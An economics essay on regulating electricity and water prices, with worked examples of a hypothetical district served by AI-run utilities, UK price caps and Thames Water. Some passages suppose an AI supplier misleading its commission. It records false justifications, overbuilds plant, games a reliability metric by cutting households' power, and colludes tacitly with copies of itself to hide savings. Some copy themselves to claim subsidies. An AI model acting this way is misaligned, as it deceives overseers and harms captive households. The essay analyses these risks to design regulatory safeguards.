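Suppose $40 million of the total pays for the network. The network has to be big enough for the busiest hour of the year, so the commission might divide this cost by each class's use in that hour. The data centers draw about 91 megawatts day and night. Households average only 23, but on a hot evening they might draw 61, which is 40% of the combined load. The households' share of the network cost would double from $8 million to $16 million. Spread over their 200 GWh, the extra $8 million adds 4 cents per kWh.

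Households would then pay 18 cents and data centers 13 cents. A household's bill would rise by $400 a year, almost as much as under fair value, although the utility would still collect $140 million and earn the same profit.

Either division is defensible. Use at the peak is a good guide to what made the network expensive if all the customers were there when the utility planned it. But if the utility enlarged the network to serve new data centers, the households didn't cause that expense and arguably shouldn't share it. When the U.S. Supreme Court (1945) reviewed how a commission had divided a gas pipeline's costs among several kinds of business, it held that fairness, "not mere mathematics", should govern.

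Peak shares are also easy to manipulate. If the data centers could predict the busiest hour and halve their use during it, the households' share of the network cost would rise to 57% and their price to about 21.4 cents. Large customers in Texas have long reduced their transmission charges this way. Such cuts can let a utility build a smaller network, but once the network exists, they mainly shift its cost to customers who didn't cut, probably including families cooking dinner in a heat wave.

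An AI-run supplier would have reason to divide costs in favor of the data centers, because they can leave and the households can't. If the supplier's owner also ran the data centers, the owner would gain from every dollar shifted onto household bills, and that gain wouldn't appear in the utility's accounts.

### Overbuilding and excess returns

Cost-of-service regulation also affects what a utility chooses to build. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson analyzed a firm whose allowed return, s, is higher than its cost of capital, r. If the firm always earns exactly s, its profit above the cost of capital is:

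(s − r) × K

where K is the rate base. It can increase this profit only by enlarging K.

Suppose the district's utility needs to relieve an overloaded line, and its capital really costs 6%. New wires would cost $10 million, and customers would pay $1.2 million a year for them in return and depreciation. Software that makes better use of the existing wires would cost half as much, $600,000 a year. But the utility earns no profit on the software because it is an operating cost, while the wires would earn shareholders $100,000 a year more than the cost of the capital. A utility that cares only about profit would therefore propose the wires.

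Until recently, economists considered the evidence for this effect weak. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis compared successive rate cases for the same utility and found that a rise of one percentage point in the return on equity led to 3% to 4% more capital. In the 2026 version of their paper, the estimate is 2% to 4%. They found no clear increase in total operating costs, which fits the theory, since utilities earn no return on those. But some of the increase in capital may be existing plant that changed owners. Averch and Johnson's model also predicts the opposite response to a change in the allowed return: a lower return leads the firm to hold more plant, as long as the return stays above the cost of capital. The finding therefore supports the general idea of a bias toward capital better than it supports this model.

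The effect depends on returns that exceed the cost of capital, and several researchers have found that they do. Rode and Fischbeck (2019), in *Regulated equity returns*, examined 1,596 American electric rate cases from 1980 to 2018. The average return that commissions allowed shareholders rose from 2.77 percentage points above the ten-year Treasury yield in 1980 to 6.68 points above it in 2018.

Shareholders might have needed this premium if utilities had become riskier. Rode and Fischbeck tested that with the capital asset pricing model, which many commissions say they use:

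return on equity = risk-free rate + β × market risk premium

β measures how strongly a stock moves with the whole market, and the market risk premium is the extra return investors expect from stocks. A utility's β rises if it borrows more or its business becomes riskier. Utilities' borrowing, their business risk and the market risk premium were all lower in 2018 than in 1980, which should have reduced the gap between allowed returns and Treasury yields. That gap is probably smaller now, because Treasury yields rose sharply in 2022 while allowed returns moved little.

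The model's result depends on inputs that are open to dispute. With a risk-free rate of 4%, a β of 0.6 and a market premium of 5 points give a return of 7%, while a β of 0.9 and a premium of 6.5 points give 9.85%. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis therefore calculated several versions. Allowed returns over the past three decades were 2 to 5 points too high in their central version and 0.5 to 2 points too high in the version most favorable to utilities. The two estimate that the excess has cost American consumers an average of $7 billion a year, with a range of $3 billion to $11 billion. Most of this comes directly from the higher returns and only a modest part from the additional plant.

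Consumer advocates have used this evidence. Ellis (2025), in *Rate of Return Equals Cost of Capital*, proposes a formula to stop investor-owned utilities from overcharging. Tait, Sturgis and Green (2026), in *Paying for Their Profits*, calculate that utility profits averaged nearly 13% of revenue from 2021 to 2024. That figure is weaker evidence of overcharging than it looks, because utilities own a lot of plant for every dollar of sales, so even a fair return takes a large share of the bill. In the example district, shareholders earn an ordinary return on equity and still receive $19.6 million of the $140 million in revenue, or 14%.

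The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *New Aii Report Finds Utility ROEs Have Trended Downward Over Two Decades* (2026) warns that caps on returns could harm investment in the grid. The downward trend doesn't show that returns are low enough, since a falling return can still be too high. The warning about investment deserves more attention, because a commission that set returns too low might not find out until the wires failed. But Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that British regulators allowed returns up to 4 percentage points lower than American regulators did and still attracted enough investment.

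The stakes are moderate for the district's households. If shareholders needed only the 7.3% return that Maryland's consumer advocate recommended, the excess return would cost each household about $50 a year, compared with $2,600 if price regulation were lost altogether.

### When AI writes the filings and checks the invoices

A utility knows more about its costs than its commission does, and uses that advantage. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that utilities wait longer to file a new case when their current return is generous. As a result, allowed returns rise quickly after interest rates rise but fall slowly after rates fall. An AI-run supplier could time its filings better than human managers and tailor its testimony to everything the commissioners have written. This might raise its return by a few tenths of a percentage point, which would cost a household in the example district less than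 $10 a year.

The supplier has much more to gain from planning. It knows the condition of every transformer, and its model of the network may be the only good one. If it persuaded the commission to approve $100 million of plant that the district didn't need, the return and depreciation would add $120 a year to each household's bill. This could be easier if AI reduced the district's operating costs, because the commission might not notice extra plant and profits absorbing the savings. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found some evidence that commissions allow higher returns when wholesale energy is cheap, perhaps because commissions care most about the total bill.

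AI could help the commission too. Commission staff can read only a sample of a utility's invoices. With AI they could read all of them, compare each price with what other utilities pay, and find costs that belong to the owner's other businesses. If 3% of the district's operating costs were padding, removing it would save each household $24 a year. Consumer advocates, who often have small budgets, could also afford to contest cases they now settle.

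An invoice shows what the utility bought and what it paid, but not whether a cheaper alternative existed, so the $10 million bill for new wires would pass an audit. Payments to the utility's parent company are also hard to judge. If the parent charged $10 million a year for the AI that runs the utility, that would add $100 to every household's bill. The invoice would be genuine, and regulators might have no market price to compare it with. Regulators of the old Bell telephone companies faced the same problem when those companies bought equipment from a sister firm, Western Electric.

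To judge such costs, the commission would need to examine the supplier's reasoning. Much as the Kentucky attorney general demanded working spreadsheets, the commission could require the planning model itself, with its instructions and a record of the options it rejected, and then run it under different assumptions. Utilities normally have to prove that their costs are reasonable, so the commission could disallow any investment whose justification it couldn't reproduce. This would give the supplier a strong reason to keep usable records, which most utilities reportedly can't yet do for their AI systems. Even so, a capable AI could record a convincing justification for a choice it had made on other grounds.

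Excess returns are easier to correct because the regulator doesn't need the supplier's private information. Vermont's commission has used a rule that moves the return on equity by half of any change in Treasury yields, which are public. Such a rule also removes the advantage of waiting to file a rate case, but it still needs a sensible starting point. If fast economic growth raised returns on safe investments everywhere, *Bluefield* and *Hope* would entitle the supplier's investors to higher returns too. At a 15% return on the rate base, the district's price would be 17.2 cents. The formula also doesn't protect households from higher operating costs, including increases caused by AI companies outbidding the utility for fuel or equipment.

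Better auditing could also weaken a supplier's reason to economize. If the district's utility cuts its operating costs by $5 million between rate cases, it keeps the money until the commission next resets its rates. A commission that could audit every invoice could reset rates every month. Customers would then receive each saving almost at once, but a supplier that cared only about profit would have little reason to look for more savings.

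## Price caps

Under a price cap, the regulator sets a ceiling on prices that moves by formula for several years. Because the ceiling is not adjusted to the supplier's costs during that period, the supplier keeps whatever it saves and so has a reason to economize.

Britain developed the modern price cap while preparing to sell British Telecom (BT), the state telephone company. Officials wanted to limit BT's rate of return, roughly as American commissions do. Alan Walters, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher's economic adviser, wanted a profit levy linked to output. The industry minister, who hoped for "regulation with a light rein", asked the economist Stephen Littlechild to compare the two. In *Incentive Regulation from the Inside* (Littlechild, 2024), he recalls that his draft of December 1982 rejected both. With about a week left, he borrowed the idea of a price cap from an abandoned BT bond,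 which would have required the company to keep its price increases at least two percentage points below inflation.

Littlechild's *Regulation of British Telecommunications' Profitability* (1983) turned this into a general formula, RPI − X:

next year's price ≤ this year's price × (1 + RPI − X)

An RPI − X cap limits a supplier's yearly price rises to RPI minus X. RPI is the yearly change in the Retail Price Index, formerly Britain's usual measure of inflation, and X is a percentage that the regulator fixes in advance. If inflation is 5% and X is 3%, prices may rise by up to 2%. The regulator does not have to audit the supplier's costs each year, and padding them does not raise the price.

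Littlechild thought the government and BT could negotiate X in a few weeks, but they took about fifteen months to settle on 3%. He and his colleague Michael Beesley had described the cap as a stopgap until competition arrived, and unsuitable where none was expected. But in 1986 Littlechild recommended it for water, which has no prospect of competition, because he thought it was simpler than limiting profits and less likely to discourage companies from cutting costs.

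### Five years of savings in the example district

Suppose the district's commission replaces its rate cases with a five-year cap. Inflation is 3% and X is 2%, so the price may rise by 1% a year. Meanwhile AI cuts the utility's unit cost, which includes an ordinary return to investors, by 10% a year.

| Year | Capped price (cents per kWh) | Unit cost (cents per kWh) | Extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|
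| Start | 14.0 | 14.0 | – |
| 1 | 14.1 | 12.6 | $15 million |
| 2 | 14.3 | 11.3 | $29 million |
| 3 | 14.4 | 10.2 | $42 million |
| 4 | 14.6 | 9.2 | $54 million |
| 5 | 14.7 | 8.3 | $64 million |

Over five years the extra profit comes to about $205 million, or about $2,050 per household. That is slightly more than the $200 million shareholders have invested in the utility. Households still gain something, because the price falls by about 9% after inflation and stays well below the bypass cost of 40 cents.

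Savings this large are probably near the limit of what AI could achieve in five years. Depreciation, taxes and the return to investors make up 6 of the original 14 cents, and better software does little to reduce the cost of wires already in the ground. If those 6 cents stayed the same, operating costs would have to fall from $80 million to about $23 million.

A week after ministers announced the plan for BT, an MP named Eggar asked in the House of Commons whether the formula assumed "that there will not be significant cost reductions in equipment" (Hansard, 1983). In *The Regulation of Privatized Monopolies in the United Kingdom*, Beesley and Littlechild (1989) concluded that price regulation is likely to work better where technology changes slowly.

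A commission that expected the savings could set X at 13%, and the price would follow the cost down to 8.3 cents. But if the unit cost stayed at 14 cents, the utility would be losing $57 million a year by the fifth year. It would have to neglect the network, go bankrupt or persuade the commission to abandon the cap.

### Resetting the cap

When a cap expires, the regulator chooses a new starting price and a new X. British regulators came to do this by estimating the revenue requirement of an efficient company. A supplier's spending therefore eventually affects its prices, and padding its costs may let it charge more under the next cap even though it gains nothing under the current one.

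The regulator also has to decide how quickly to pass past savings on to customers. In 1994 Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, set price limits that it expected to bring most companies' returns down from around 13% to 6% or 7% over ten years. If the district's price fell in equal steps from 14.7 to 8.3 cents over a second five-year period while costs stayed at 8.3 cents, customers would pay another $129 million above cost, which an immediate cut to 8.3 cents would avoid.

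More frequent resets give customers a larger share of each saving, but they also lead to fewer savings. Suppose the district's utility could spend $12 million of its shareholders' money on software that saves $5 million a year. Just after a reset, it would keep five years of savings, or $25 million, and would buy the software. With two years left before the next reset, it would keep only $10 million, so it would wait until after the reset. If the commission reset the price every year, the utility would never buy the software and customers would never get the savings. Because each saving lowers the next cap, the supplier has a reason to hold savings back, which economists call the ratchet effect.

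The strength of the effect is disputed. Britain's regional electricity companies began their first five-year caps in 1990, and their profits soon far exceeded forecasts. MPs and newspapers demanded an early reset. Littlechild, by then the electricity regulator, refused, arguing that breaking the five-year promise would raise the cost of capital by more than customers would gain. The economist Dieter Helm replied that the companies would have cut costs anyway and that high profits had allowed them "a more leisurely approach". Littlechild eventually proposed large price reductions, then reopened his own review and made them larger. In 1997 a new government took £5.2 billion from the privatized utilities in a windfall tax.

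A cap that leaves a supplier with profits as large as those in the example district would probably come under the same pressure. The commission could plan for this by requiring the utility to share its gains with customers from the start. If the utility had to return half of any difference between price and cost, customers would receive $32 million in the fifth year and the utility would still have a reason to cut costs. The commission could also let the utility keep each saving for the same fixed number of years, regardless of when it made the saving, so that it would gain nothing by waiting for a reset.

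AI could make the ratchet effect stronger. A human manager who expects to leave in three years may cut costs now and leave a successor to deal with the tighter cap. An AI system told to maximize long-run profit doesn't have that reason to cut costs early.

Regulators can avoid the ratchet effect by setting each company's cap from other companies' costs, which the company's own savings do not affect. Ofwat relies heavily on such comparisons. They work only if the companies act independently. If copies of one AI system ran every utility in the comparison, they might all hold back the same savings, even without communicating, and the regulator would have no more efficient company to compare them with.

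### The cap on household energy bills

Britain's best-known price cap, set by the energy regulator Ofgem, has since January 2019 limited what retail suppliers may charge households on default tariffs, mostly people who have not chosen a fixed deal. These households can switch suppliers, so the cap mainly protects people who don't shop around rather than captive consumers.

*Changes to energy price cap between 1 October and 31 December 2026* explains that Ofgem now recalculates its energy price cap every three months from estimates of wholesale energy costs, network charges, taxes and other costs. In 2021, when Ofgem updated the cap only twice a year, wholesale prices rose so fast that more than two dozen suppliers failed, partly because they could not charge what their energy cost.

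The cap for the last quarter of 2026 is equivalent to £1,723 a year for a typical household with gas and electricity. It rises 26% to £2,166 on January 1, 2027, after increases of 13% in July and 4% in October. *UK energy bills to rise 26% to £2,166 from January 2027* (The News International, 2026) attributes the January increase to higher wholesale gas prices caused by conflict in the Middle East. The cap limits the unit rate and the daily standing charge, so a household that uses more energy pays more.

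A retail cap of this kind stops a supplier from widening its margin, but it passes increases in the cost of energy on to households within months. Under RPI − X, a supplier whose costs jump must absorb the increase until the next reset, unless the formula makes an exception. A descendant of RPI − X still governs the network charges within the retail cap. The latest network controls added £66 a year to the typical bill in April 2026, according to Ofgem.

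### Water in England and Wales

Water companies have operated under caps since 1989 without competing for households, so their record is the best available evidence on how caps protect captive consumers. When the government sold the ten regional water authorities, it wrote off most of their debts. It also let their prices rise 3% to 7% a year faster than inflation for the first five years to pay for better water quality. The formula became RPI ± K because of the industry's heavy investment programs, according to the National Audit Office (2002). Ofwat has reset the limits every five years, and now caps each company's revenue and uses a newer inflation index.

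The results vary by service. In *Reforming the water sector* (2026), the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee found that drinking water works relatively well and that bathing water has improved since privatization. But it described frequent pollution and too many interruptions to supply.

Leakage rose in the early years, to about 5.1 billion liters a day in 1994–95. After a drought the next year forced Yorkshire Water to bring in water by tanker, ministers announced mandatory leakage targets. By 2000–01 leakage had fallen to about 3.2 billion liters. It has fallen only a little since then, and the companies still lose about a fifth of the water they supply.

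Sewage is the worst part of the record. England's Environment Agency counted 2,801 pollution incidents by water companies in 2024, including 75 serious ones, and the total was up 29% in a year. Storm overflows, which release untreated sewage when heavy rain fills the sewers, ran for 3.6 million hours that year. Part of the apparent deterioration since the 2010s is due to better monitoring, because most overflows had no monitor until a few years ago.

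Thames Water, which supplies about 16 million people in and around London, has had the worst financial trouble. While a group of investors led by the Australian bank Macquarie owned it, from 2006 to 2017, its debt rose from about £3.4 billion to £10.8 billion and it paid out nearly £3 billion in dividends. By September 30, 2026, its debt was £19.81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Thames Water Pre-Tax Profit Falls to £156 Million as Debt Climbs* (2026). Its six-month pre-tax profit fell to £156 million from £414 million a year earlier, though revenue barely changed, at £1.96 billion, according to Business Quarter's *Thames Water debt rises as profits fall* (2026).

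Thames Water's senior lenders have proposed a rescue in which they would put in £3.5 billion of equity, write off £6.4 billion of debt and give the government a "golden share" with veto powers, according to Reuters' *Thames Water's creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid* (2026). Ofwat expects to decide early in 2027, and the government can veto the deal. In September 2026 the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee urged ministers to refuse the deal because the lenders wanted relief from fines for pollution and poor service in return. The committee preferred special administration, in which a court-appointed administrator keeps the water running while the company finds new owners.

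Thames reported 18% fewer sewage spills in the six months to September and record infrastructure spending of £1.52 billion. A very hot summer may have reduced spills, since overflows run mainly when it rains. Repair crews fixed about 1,000 leaks a week, 44% more than a year earlier, but the company said leaks had also increased. In November it received another one-star environmental rating, which a local MP complained about in *Thames Water* (Dillon, 2026).

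Ofwat's latest price review, in December 2024, allowed water companies to spend £104 billion over five years and raise average bills by 36% before inflation. Anglian, Northumbrian, Southern, Wessex and South East Water appealed to the Competition and Markets Authority for £2.7 billion more. In October 2025 the authority provisionally allowed £556 million, about a fifth of what they had asked for.

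By then the government had decided to replace Ofwat. The *Final Report* (2025) of its Independent Water Commission, chaired by the former central banker Jon Cunliffe, recommended that a single regulator oversee prices, water companies' environmental performance and drinking water. The five-yearly review would remain, but the law firm Slaughter and May (2025) noted that it would follow a new "supervisory" approach, with regulators who know each company well. Ministers agreed to abolish Ofwat on the day the report came out in July 2025, and published their plans in January 2026. The law to carry them out had still not reached Parliament on December 2, according to the Liberal Democrats' *DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill*. Ofwat is therefore still negotiating the future of the country's largest water company.

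### How much of this the cap caused

The cap gave companies a reason to put off maintenance. A company that spends less than its allowance on pipes and pumps keeps at least part of the difference, and the damage may not appear until after the next reset. Comparisons between companies can make this worse, because low spending looks efficient if all of them neglect their pipes. The Cunliffe commission, which reported after 35 years of regulation, proposed mechanisms to guarantee enough money for maintenance (The Water Network, *Five key takeaways from the landmark water sector review*). It also wanted companies to map and assess the condition of their assets (CMS, *A change in course for the water industry*, 2025).

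The debt has a different cause. A regulator usually allows a return based on a standard mix of debt and equity, and owners who borrow more than that can keep the gain. In the example district, the utility has $400 million of capital, half of it borrowed at 4.2%, and its shareholders earn 9.8% on the other half. If they borrowed 80% at the same rate, they could take $120 million out of the company and earn 18.2% on the $80 million they left in. But a $15 million rise in costs would then wipe out the year's profit, whereas with half its capital borrowed the utility would still make $4.6 million.

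Cost-of-service regulation would create the same temptation if an American commission ignored the company's actual borrowing. A price cap makes heavy debt more dangerous, because the company cannot quickly recover unexpected costs, but it doesn't require the company to borrow. Other companies' results under Ofwat support this distinction. For 2024, the Environment Agency gave Severn Trent its top rating of four stars and gave Thames one. Private profit doesn't fully explain poor performance either, since Welsh Water, which has had no shareholders since 2001, has also had a poor pollution record.

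Weak enforcement probably explains much of the sewage problem. Water companies have long supplied much of the data regulators use to judge them, and some of it was false. In 2019 Southern Water agreed to pay £126 million after Ofwat found it had manipulated sampling of its treated wastewater. Welsh Water accepted a £40 million package in 2024 after misreporting leakage. The Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee asked for clear inspection levels and better checks on company data, and thought frequent minor pollution was going unpunished.

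The companies reply that Ofwat kept bills too low to pay for the network the public now wants. Thames's former shareholders refused to put in more money in March 2024 and called its business plan "uninvestable" under Ofwat's terms, according to MyFinanceReporter's *Thames Water Creditors Propose Enhanced £1 Billion Rescue Package* (2025). Investors elsewhere have continued to invest. South East Water's *Half-year Financial Report* for 2026 shows a pre-tax loss of £22.9 million, after £29 million of costs from heatwave incidents, and says shareholders have promised a further £50 million.

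Their complaint has some merit. Average bills fell in real terms for much of the 2010s, and the competition authority granted limited extra money, which suggests that Ofwat had been too strict in places. But bills have risen over the longer run, by 44% in real terms since 1991 according to the UK Parliament motion *Public ownership of Thames Water*. Low allowances also can't explain why Thames's owners took dividends while its debt tripled. If they thought the allowances were inadequate, they could have left the money in the company.

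### A cap on price and a floor on quality

A supplier under a price cap can still deliver less for the same money, so a cap protects consumers only if someone can enforce a standard of service. The water industry offers a rough comparison, because the same companies, under the same caps and with the same debts, did well on drinking water and badly on sewage. A separate Drinking Water Inspectorate enforces numerical limits on tap water quality. Tap water is also easier to test than thousands of sewage overflows, and customers complain quickly when it tastes wrong, so inspection doesn't explain all of the difference. Leakage fell after ministers set mandatory targets, which also suggests that enforceable standards improve service.

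The penalty for poor service has to outweigh what a supplier saves by providing it:

p × F > S

where S is the saving, F the penalty and p the chance that the regulator detects the failure and collects. Suppose the district's utility saves $3 million a year by trimming fewer trees near its lines, which causes more power cuts. If the regulator would catch it one time in four, the penalty must exceed $12 million. Better measurement allows a smaller penalty: at p = 0.9, anything above $3.3 million would do.

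Large penalties are also less effective when a company is nearly insolvent. In 2025 Ofwat fined Thames £122.7 million for sewage failures and improper dividends. Insisting on payment may push such a company into collapse, but relenting encourages other companies to borrow. The MPs' committee therefore asked for faster turnaround orders and a credible threat of special administration instead of ever larger fines. A commission could act earlier, before the money leaves the company, by limiting debt and blocking dividends while service is below standard.

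An AI-run supplier would make the choice of standard more important, because it could find the cheapest way to satisfy whatever the commission measured. Suppose the commission required that power cuts average no more than two hours a year, weighted by energy use. Data centers use 80% of the district's power, so the utility could give them uninterrupted service, leave every household without electricity for ten hours a year, and still meet the standard exactly. The commission would need a separate limit for households and readings from meters that the utility does not control.

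## Prices that rise because humans are outbid

Rate cases and price caps keep a supplier's price near its cost, at least in the long run. They do little when the cost itself rises because other buyers will pay more for the same fuel, land, water or equipment. A markup and a higher cost can each make a household's bill unaffordable, but rate regulation removes only the markup.

### One price, two causes

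The example district spends $60 million of its $80 million in annual operating costs on fuel and on power bought from other generators. If digital demand tripled the price of both, the district's revenue requirement would rise from $140 million to $260 million, and its price from 14 to 26 cents per kWh. A monopolist whose costs had not changed could also charge 26 cents.

| Millions of dollars a year | Today | Markup | Scarcity |
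|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel and bought-in power | 60 | 60 | 180 |
| Other operating costs | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Depreciation and taxes | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Return at 7% | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Excess profit before tax | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| Total | 140 | 260 | 260 |
| Price per kWh | 14 cents | 26 cents | 26 cents |

Each household pays $2,600 in both cases. If a markup caused the increase, the commission can order the price back to 14 cents and the utility will still earn its 7%. If scarcity caused it, the same order would use up the shareholders' $200 million in about two years, and the utility would probably run out of money for fuel before then.

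If gas costs no more to extract than before, the extra $120 million is profit for the gas producers and for the generators that sell to the utility. Economists call this a scarcity rent, meaning income that the owner of something limited earns because buyers compete for it. The district's commission has no power over those sellers. But if the utility's owner also owned the gas wells, the commission could refuse to count the full market price as a cost. The commission should therefore find out who gets the money before it accepts that a price has risen because of scarcity.

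Bypass offers less protection here than it does against a markup. If fuel prices rose to about 5.3 times today's level, the regulated price would reach the bypass cost of 40 cents. But data center operators short of power would also bid for panels and batteries, so the bypass cost could rise along with the regulated price.

### The claim that AI could price people out of necessities

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that competition from AI could raise prices this way across the whole economy. As AI replaces human labor, people lose the wages that most of them live on, while AI systems command a growing share of resources. If AI systems can also use land, energy and raw materials more efficiently than people can, they will outbid people for these inputs. Necessities could then become "increasingly unaffordable for humans" even while the economy produced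 more than ever and some goods, such as entertainment, were abundant. Markets might also stop maintaining supply chains that only humans need.

Kulveit and colleagues present this as the more extreme of two possibilities. In the milder one, people keep their living standards through capital income or government transfers but lose influence over what the economy produces.

The economists Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) also warn, in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, that a human economy and an AI economy growing side by side could conflict over energy, land and minerals. There is a partial precedent among humans. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) cites the role of biofuels in recent famines, when fuel for vehicles competed with food for poor people.

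A simple model shows what the outcome depends on. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, writes total output as:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Here A is the level of technology, L is labor, K is capital and W is land, which nobody can produce more of. The exponents add up to 1. If AI can do every job, L includes AI workers as well as human ones. In a competitive market each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output, so the wage is aY/L. By the same reasoning, the rent on a unit of land is cY/W. Dividing the second by the first gives:

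rent / wage = (c/a) × (L/W)

Suppose output grows tenfold while the workforce, including AIs, grows a hundredfold. The wage falls to a tenth and the rent rises tenfold, so a person has to work a hundred times as long to rent the same field. Better technology doesn't change this ratio, although it could still help by increasing the food each field produces.

Barnett guesses that human wages have about a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100, though he thinks innovation could keep wages up for many years first. He stresses that people could live on dividends, welfare or charity instead of wages. In his model the owners of capital together receive bY, so a family that kept a fixed share of the capital would see its income rise tenfold, as fast as the rent. Whether people can still afford land therefore depends largely on what they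 own and on whether AIs respect their ownership.

### Whether human incomes could keep up

The optimistic reply is that growth would make even small savings valuable. The economist Philip Trammell argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026 that if capital became productive enough to automate a lot of work, interest rates would probably be high and machine-made goods would quickly get cheaper. Even without redistribution, he said, "a little bit of savings will save a lot of people."

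Much of what a utility buys is machine-made, including solar panels, batteries and wires. Land isn't, but at present it is far from scarce. Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Growiec and colleagues report that natural resources earn less than 5% of all income, a share that has stayed fairly flat. Local shortages can still occur, because power stations and transmission lines take years to build and demand can grow faster.

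Automation need not raise the price of scarce things at all. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with a machine-made good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a basic resource that people can either consume directly or use to make the machine-made good. If people value the fixed good and the basic resource equally, total spending on the fixed good is:

pS = M − qX

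where p is the price of the fixed good, S its supply, M the total amount of the basic resource and qX the amount that goes into the machine-made good. Suppose M is 100. If automation cuts qX from 60 to 20, people have more left to bid for land, and spending on it doubles from 40 to 80. If they respond to cheaper goods by buying so many more that qX stays at 60, land costs no more than before. But M is fixed in this model, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about buyers whose resources keep growing.

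Song also derives how much of the fixed good each group uses. If the groups have the same tastes, a group's share is the average of its share of the fixed good's ownership and its share of other purchasing power. With land as the fixed good, humans who had 2% of other purchasing power would use 1% of the land if they owned none of it and 26% if they owned half.

Many people today own too little for capital income to protect them. Trammell and Patel report that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% have no stocks. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half, and they expect cheap houses to gain little from automation. *Capitalization of the World* (Milanovic and Ranaldi, 2026) found that the share of the world's population with more than $100 a year of capital income rose from 12% in 2000 to 27% in 2020. But $100 would buy a household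 in the example district only two weeks of power at 26 cents. On the same podcast, the economist Alex Imas worried that developing countries without their own AI models or hardware could be left behind.

Wages might hold up better than Barnett fears. The economist Brian Albrecht, replying to Trammell and Patel in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), notes that most studies find firms do not easily replace labor with capital. Labor's share of income therefore need not collapse as capital accumulates. Trammell and Patel accept those findings for the past but expect them to stop holding once machines can do all the work. The studies are better evidence about the next few years than about a fully automated economy.

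Growth could therefore make power easier to afford for the average household and harder for people who own little. If a family's income doubled from $40,000 to $80,000, a $2,600 bill would take 3.25% of it, down from 3.5% today. The same bill would take 13% of a pensioner's fixed $20,000 income.

### Reserving old plant for households

A commission can decide which customers pay the world price of fuel, though it can't lower that price. Suppose an old hydroelectric dam produces 200 GWh of the district's power each year, as much as the households use. The dam needs no fuel, so the $60 million pays for the other 800 GWh. Under a uniform price, all customers share the benefit of the dam.

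If the commission reserved the dam's power for households, households would pay only their share of the utility's other costs, 8 cents per kWh, however expensive fuel became. After fuel prices tripled, the data centers would pay 30.5 cents. Compared with a uniform price of 26 cents, each household would save $1,800 a year, and the data centers would pay $36 million more.

This works only while the commission values the dam at its original cost, because under fair value the return on the dam would rise with the price of power. It also works only while the dam lasts, since a replacement would cost whatever land and equipment cost by then. And the dam can't supply new homes or electric cars without leaving less for existing uses.

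The data centers could also leave. They pay $64 million of the utility's $80 million in costs other than fuel and purchased power. If nobody took their place, the households would have to cover the full $80 million, which is 40 cents per kWh even with free power from the dam. This is less likely during a general shortage, because power would be expensive elsewhere too and other companies would want the plant.

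Some households would rather sell their cheap power to a data center than use it. Song points out that non-transferable entitlements block trades that would benefit both sides. But a family short of cash might sell its right to the power permanently and later be unable to afford any. Growiec and colleagues want to ban transfers under universal basic capital, which would give everyone a share of capital income, because the scheme would otherwise stop reducing inequality. The commission could compromise by letting households sell this year's power but not their right to next year's.

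### Putting households first in a shortage

Reserved plant doesn't help if the dam runs low and the utility can't buy enough power to replace it. A priority rule sets the order in which the utility then cuts off customers. New York's gas statute is similar in that it lets the state's commission order cuts in industrial use. On a hot evening, the example district's households draw 61 of the 152 megawatts in use. If homes came last in the order, the utility could lose 60% of its supply before cutting any of them off.

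The data centers would lose business and would reasonably ask for lower rates in return. The commission would need to know what each data center does, since cutting off one that runs the water company's pumps would hurt households too. Giving households priority wouldn't fully protect them if the shortage exceeded what the data centers use. It also couldn't make a gas producer sell to the district if a buyer elsewhere offered more.

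### Charging new customers for the costs they cause

Suppose fuel prices have tripled but a utility still has contracts at the old price, which averages 6 cents per kWh sold. New data centers then need another 400 GWh, which the utility can buy only at 18 cents per kWh. If it averages the two prices, everyone pays 9.4 cents per kWh for fuel and purchased power, and each household's bill rises by about $340 a year. If the data centers pay the 18 cents, existing customers pay nothing extra. AEP Ohio's tariff for new data centers applies a similar principle to network capacity.

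The protection ends when the old contracts expire, because the utility must then buy fuel for all its customers at a market price that the newcomers have helped to raise. A data center in another state may raise that price just as much, but the district's commission can't charge that data center anything.

### Lifeline rates

A lifeline rate is a low price for the first block of power a household uses. Suppose the commission charges 10 cents per kWh for each household's first 3,000 kWh a year, when the average cost is 26 cents. The discount costs $9.6 million a year, and recovering that from all other sales raises their price to 27 cents. An average household saves about $410 a year, and one that uses only 3,000 kWh saves $480.

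If the data centers avoid contributing, perhaps by threatening to leave, households have to fund the discount themselves. The price beyond the first block then rises to about 33 cents, and the average household saves nothing. People in small apartments gain at the expense of heavy users, some of whom are poor families in badly insulated houses with electric heating.

The discount gets more expensive as scarcity worsens. At an average cost of 50 cents, it would take $24 million a year. The total also depends on how many customers qualify. If every new human or AI received resources from a common pool, the population would probably grow until it used them up, according to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of part of a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If each digital mind counted as a household, it could get another block of discounted power by copying itself. The commission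 would have to restrict the discount to humans or cap the amount of power sold at that rate.

The government could give households cash instead. Song shows that people are generally at least as well off with cash as with goods that cost the same, because they can choose what to buy. But Song also shows that providing the good directly is the cheapest way to guarantee a minimum level of use. And a fixed payment buys less as prices rise. A $480 payment would match the lifeline discount when power cost 26 cents, but at 50 cents the discount would be worth $1,200.

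Taxes could fund either kind of help without relying on the utility's other customers. Growiec and colleagues discuss taxes on land, which owners can't move abroad, and on energy, which meters already measure. An energy tax would raise household bills unless households were exempt. The survey favors taxing capital, or having more people own it, because its model predicts that capital such as computing hardware and robots will eventually earn nearly all income.

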